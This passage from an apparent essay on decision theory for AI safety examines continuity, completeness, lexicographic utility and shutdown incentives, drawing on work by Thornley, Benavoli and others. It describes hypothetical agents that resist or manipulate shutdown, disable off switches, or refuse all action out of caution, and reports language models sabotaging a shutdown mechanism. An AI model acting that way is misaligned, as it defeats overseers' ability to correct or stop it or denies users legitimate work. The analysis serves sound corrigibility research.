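A second way to repair the argument is to drop continuity and predict only that advanced AI will satisfy the other axioms. We could then use Hausner's theorem to model the system formally. Bales worries that such models allow so many kinds of behaviour that we would learn little from them.

He is more sympathetic to a third repair, which keeps continuity as a simplifying assumption. As with people, the assumption is harmless for describing choices a system has already made, but less so for predicting new ones.

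Bales's objections to the other two premises further weaken the case for continuity. He argues that competition may not eliminate preferences that can be money-pumped. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. People can also exploit an AI system through false information or threats, which work just as well against expected utility maximisers. Making a system's preferences fit the axioms also takes effort and computing power that developers could use to improve other abilities. If those improvements can be worth more than avoiding sure losses, developers have even less reason to remove a violation of continuity, which doesn't lead to sure losses.

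His objection to the last premise is that we can interpret any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we can describe outcomes however we like. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back seems to have cyclic preferences, but they may value a banana more than an apple at the first moment, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. With this much freedom, a lexicographic agent's actual choices would count as maximising expected utility too. The claim that AI will maximise expected utility is therefore informative only if we also know something about its utility function, and any prediction may depend mostly on that knowledge.

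### What the first scale predicts

An AI system that violates only continuity still maximises expected utility on its first scale, and uses any further scales only to break ties. If an ordinary expected utility maximiser prefers one option to another, so does a lexicographic agent whose first scale is the same utility function. The two can differ only when the ordinary agent is indifferent.

This lets us carry over some results about power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether an agent with randomly generated goals would be more likely than not to seek power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises a real-valued expected utility, but is sceptical of the coherence argument for this assumption. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default. But we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they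 offer without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

If we generated a lexicographic agent's first scale in the same random way, its strict preferences would follow the same pattern. But the people who propose lexicographic AI would choose the first scale deliberately, and they usually want one with just two levels, such as safe and unsafe. A smooth random draw would almost never produce a scale like that. We therefore have to look at what comes first:

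| First priority | Second priority | Resources | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | Avoid upsetting people | Gathers whatever raises expected output | Resists if it would reduce output |
| Prevent deaths from any cause | Do the user's work | Gathers whatever lowers the risk | Resists if it could prevent more deaths by running |
| Cause no deaths itself | Do the user's work | Avoids them if using them carries a risk | Welcomes it if acting carries any risk |
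| Obey shutdown instructions | Do the user's work | Gathers them for work, if obedience is unaffected | Obeys, but may try not to receive the instruction |

The lack of continuity makes the system in the first row more dangerous. If it gave people's feelings some finite weight, it might stop when another paperclip would upset too many of them, whereas the lexicographic system would upset everyone for a one-in-a-trillion chance of one more paperclip.

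The second and third rows differ only in whose actions count. A system that aims to prevent all deaths has reasons to keep running and to acquire anything that might help, and no amount of the user's work would be enough to make it stop. A system that aims only to avoid causing deaths itself might refuse to do anything, because almost any action could contribute to an accident. Developers could describe either system as putting human life first.

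### Dropping completeness instead

Giving up completeness weakens these predictions much more. Two theorems, one of them Thornley's, suggest that useful agents will usually have a preference about when they are shut down, but both assume completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them, so making the long run slightly better leads it to prefer that run, and it may then resist shutdown. Making the short run slightly better could lead it to seek shutdown.

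Lexicographic agents have this problem too, because their preferences are complete. If anything, their indifference is easier to break, since two runs must tie on every scale and improving one run on any scale breaks the tie.

Incomplete preferences can be more robust. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves roughly like a person certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

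Suppose an agent will make 5 paperclips if someone shuts it down early and 50 otherwise, and the chance of early shutdown is one half. It could use one paperclip's worth of materials to disable the off switch, which would reduce that chance to 1 per cent. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would do so, because its expected output would rise from 27.5 to about 48.6. A lexicographic agent that put paperclips first would do the same. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the switch alone yields 5 paperclips rather than 4 with early shutdown, and 50 rather than 49 without it, so the agent doesn't disable the switch.

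Agents with incomplete preferences also face a money pump. Someone who prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, ending up worse off. Thornley replies that an agent can refuse to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This never requires it to act against a preference, because it had no preference between pistachio and plain mint. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect present choices, but a developer only needs to be able to train the agent to do it. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds as a prediction about AI behaviour, though he doesn't defend this at length.

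Completeness also matters to the case for continuity, because Gustafsson assumes it in his argument for the axiom. Without it, the argument fails for the person who judged jobs by pay and meaning. They violate the Archimedean version because they prefer no mixture of jobs A and C to job B. But they don't prefer B to all these mixtures, because many of them offer higher expected pay. So they need not pay a fixed amount to avoid a tiny risk of C, as the money pump requires. If advanced AI systems have incomplete preferences, we don't have even a near money pump as a reason to expect them to satisfy continuity.

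### Planning with safety first

Some researchers want to build AI systems that violate continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to agents that make a long series of decisions. They describe an agent's history as a sequence of events and add an assumption they call memorylessness. After any event, the agent either ranks the possible futures just as it did before, or no longer cares which of them happens. It follows that the utility of an event e followed by a sequence of events τ has the form

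u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, r is a single reward and Γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Here u and r are lists with one entry per scale, and Γ is a table of multipliers. The table lets scores on a higher-priority scale affect those on a lower-priority one, but not the reverse.

In the simplest case, there is one unsafe outcome, and the agent's first scale is the probability of avoiding it. On the second scale, each reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, because the unsafe outcome would wipe out the value of everything before it. If an agent earns 10 points now and has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the unsafe outcome afterwards, those points add 9 to its expected score.

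Shakerinava and colleagues also show that a basic result about planning doesn't depend on continuity. In ordinary problems of this kind with finitely many states and actions, some fixed rule for choosing an action in each state is best wherever the agent starts, and the rule doesn't need to randomise. They prove that this is also true for lexicographic agents.

Agents built on another common approach to safety, which maximises reward subject to a limit on risk, violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and the agent can choose between a safe action worth nothing and an action worth 10 with a 2 per cent risk. The best permitted plan is to flip a coin to choose between them, which gives an expected reward of 5 and a total risk of exactly 1 per cent.

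The theorem about fixed rules assumes that the agent discounts the future on every scale. But in the case with one unsafe outcome, the agent does not discount the probability of disaster, so the theorem does not directly cover the example that seems most relevant to AI safety. A deadline would avoid this problem, because a lexicographic agent can plan backwards from the last step, as in the proof about sure losses. The best action might then depend on how much time is left.

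These results show that an agent can plan coherently without satisfying continuity, which removes one possible reason to expect AI systems to satisfy it. They don't show that lexicographic systems would be useful. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only cases where trade-offs are unacceptable, and that good plans for such goals remain hard to find.

### Obedience before everything else

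Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, go further and argue that safe AI has to violate continuity. Non-Archimedean utilities allow infinite differences in value. An experiment in which several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task partly motivates their argument.

In their model, a robot receives an instruction either to shut down or to keep running. It then chooses whether to shut down and how to carry out its task. Benavoli and colleagues want the robot to meet three conditions:

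- If the instruction is to shut down, the robot never blocks the shutdown.
- If the instruction is to keep running, the robot never shuts itself down.
- The robot's ranking of ways to do the task doesn't depend on whether it shuts down, and its ranking of shutting down and running doesn't depend on the task.

The third condition implies that the robot's utility is the sum of a score for shutting down or running and a score for the task. The robot can then meet the other two conditions for every task only if the first score depends on the instruction, because a robot with a fixed preference for running or shutting down would sometimes disobey. A simple solution is to give the robot a bonus for obeying that is larger than any possible difference between task scores.

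Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of options, but a system may not learn about the bonus from these choices. If the data don't record which instruction the human gave, the system may learn that people usually prefer it to keep running. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the bonus in by hand and letting the system learn only the task scores from data.

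A finite bonus for obedience is enough for any fixed set of tasks, but no single finite bonus is enough for every possible number. If each task can add at most 1 point to the score, for example, a thousand tasks require a bonus above 1,000. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because all the obedient options would then have infinite utility and the robot couldn't rank them. With a lexicographic utility that compares options by obedience first and task performance second, the robot obeys however many tasks there are and can still rank the obedient options.

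### Would a large finite weight do as well?

The argument for lexicographic utility depends on the robot's tasks having unlimited total value. If the first task were worth 1 and each later task were worth 99 per cent as much as the one before, the total could never exceed 100, so a bonus of 101 would always be enough. A developer could also limit how many tasks the robot takes on before someone resets it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the finite bonus and the lexicographic utility represent the same preferences when the set of options is fixed. Their results therefore show that lexicographic utility is a convenient way to guarantee obedience without estimating what the tasks are worth, but they don't show that safe AI requires it.

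The two designs differ more when the robot is unsure whether it will succeed in obeying, for example because it might mishear an instruction or its off switch might fail. With a bonus of 101, it would accept an extra risk of disobeying of almost 1 per cent to complete one more task worth 1, which seems far too reckless. But the developer can raise the bonus to, say, 100 million. The robot would then refuse to increase its risk of disobeying by more than one in a million, even for all 100 units of task value. It would give up at most a ten-thousandth of a unit to reduce the risk by one in a trillion.

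The lexicographic robot would give up all its tasks for the same reduction. It might spend every day testing its off switch, or try to gain control of the power supply in case a failure there interfered with an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar problem with a rule against killing, which might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee. They think shutdown instructions are easier to handle because such instructions are relatively clear and developers can plan for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. This is plausible if the robot can always obey just by choosing to, since all its obedient options then tie on the first scale. If some plans make obedience even slightly more reliable than others, the options no longer tie, and the robot may never fetch the coffee.

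Neither design stops the robot from influencing which instruction it receives. The model takes the instruction as given, and the robot scores equally well on the first scale for obeying either one. Suppose it would complete five tasks if left running and two if told to shut down. Both outcomes are equally good on the first scale, so the robot prefers to be left running and has a reason to talk its owner out of pressing the button. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the timing of decisions and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. Thornley's agents have incomplete preferences, with no preference between runs of different lengths, so they avoid this incentive, which neither a second scale nor a larger bonus can remove.

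Shakerinava and colleagues also compare lexicographic ranking with a finite penalty. In their example, an agent must reach a target, and the direct route crosses an unsafe region. The lexicographic agent goes around the region, while an agent with a finite penalty for distance travelled inside it takes a short cut through. But whether it takes the short cut depends on the size of the penalty. If the region were a circle, the way around its edge would be at most about 1.57 times as long as a straight line through it, so a penalty of 0.6 metres for every metre inside would be enough to keep the agent out.

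Finite weights work well here because the agent can avoid the risk completely by giving up a limited amount of other benefits. When every plan carries some risk, an agent with a finite weight will accept slightly more of it for a large enough benefit. Developers who find this unacceptable, however small the added risk, have a reason to prefer a lexicographic design, but they should expect the system to sacrifice nearly everything else for small differences in safety. Shakerinava and colleagues grant that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known environment.

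### What have tests on language models measured?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models' choices fit the axioms, but two prominent studies provide little evidence about continuity. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models expressed more definite preferences and had fewer preference cycles, which appeared in under 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest. The value larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to its expected utility.

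Mazeika and colleagues calculated these utilities by fitting a real number to each outcome, with an allowance for random variation. A good fit shows that real numbers summarise the observed choices well, but they could summarise a lexicographic agent's choices just as well. If a model always chose one outcome over another, the method would show only that the gap between their utilities was large. They also calculated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another. The utility curves used in these calculations always give a finite exchange rate, so the results can't show whether a model considers anything infinitely more important than something else.

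Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) included a test they called continuity in *Sparks of Rationality*. They told models to maximise their monetary gain and offered them a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 with some probability and $10 otherwise. The probability of $30 rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the certain $20 to the gamble and never switched back.

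A lexicographic agent can pass this test. If it refused any chance of getting only $10, it would take the $20 at every step up to 95 per cent and switch to the gamble at 100 per cent, when $30 was certain. A model that switched back and forth would fail because it violated independence or transitivity, since those axioms imply that the gamble gets better as the chance of $30 rises. Models are also instructed to maximise money, so they can pass by calculating averages, which makes the test even less informative about their own preferences. Tak and colleagues found that models complied with the four axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, perhaps partly because their arithmetic was better.

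In the same study, models never gambled when a prompt told them to act as if they were mildly afraid. This looks more like a refusal of all risk, but a very risk-averse expected utility maximiser could have made the same choices, because the gambles offered only a 30 to 70 per cent chance of winning money.

A better test would offer the model a small gain together with a chance of something terrible, and keep lowering that chance, from one in ten to one in a trillion and beyond. If the model accepted at some point, its answers would satisfy continuity for those outcomes. As with people, repeated refusals wouldn't show a violation, because the model might still accept a smaller chance. Even if it accepted, we couldn't be sure that it would act on its answers when it was controlling something real.
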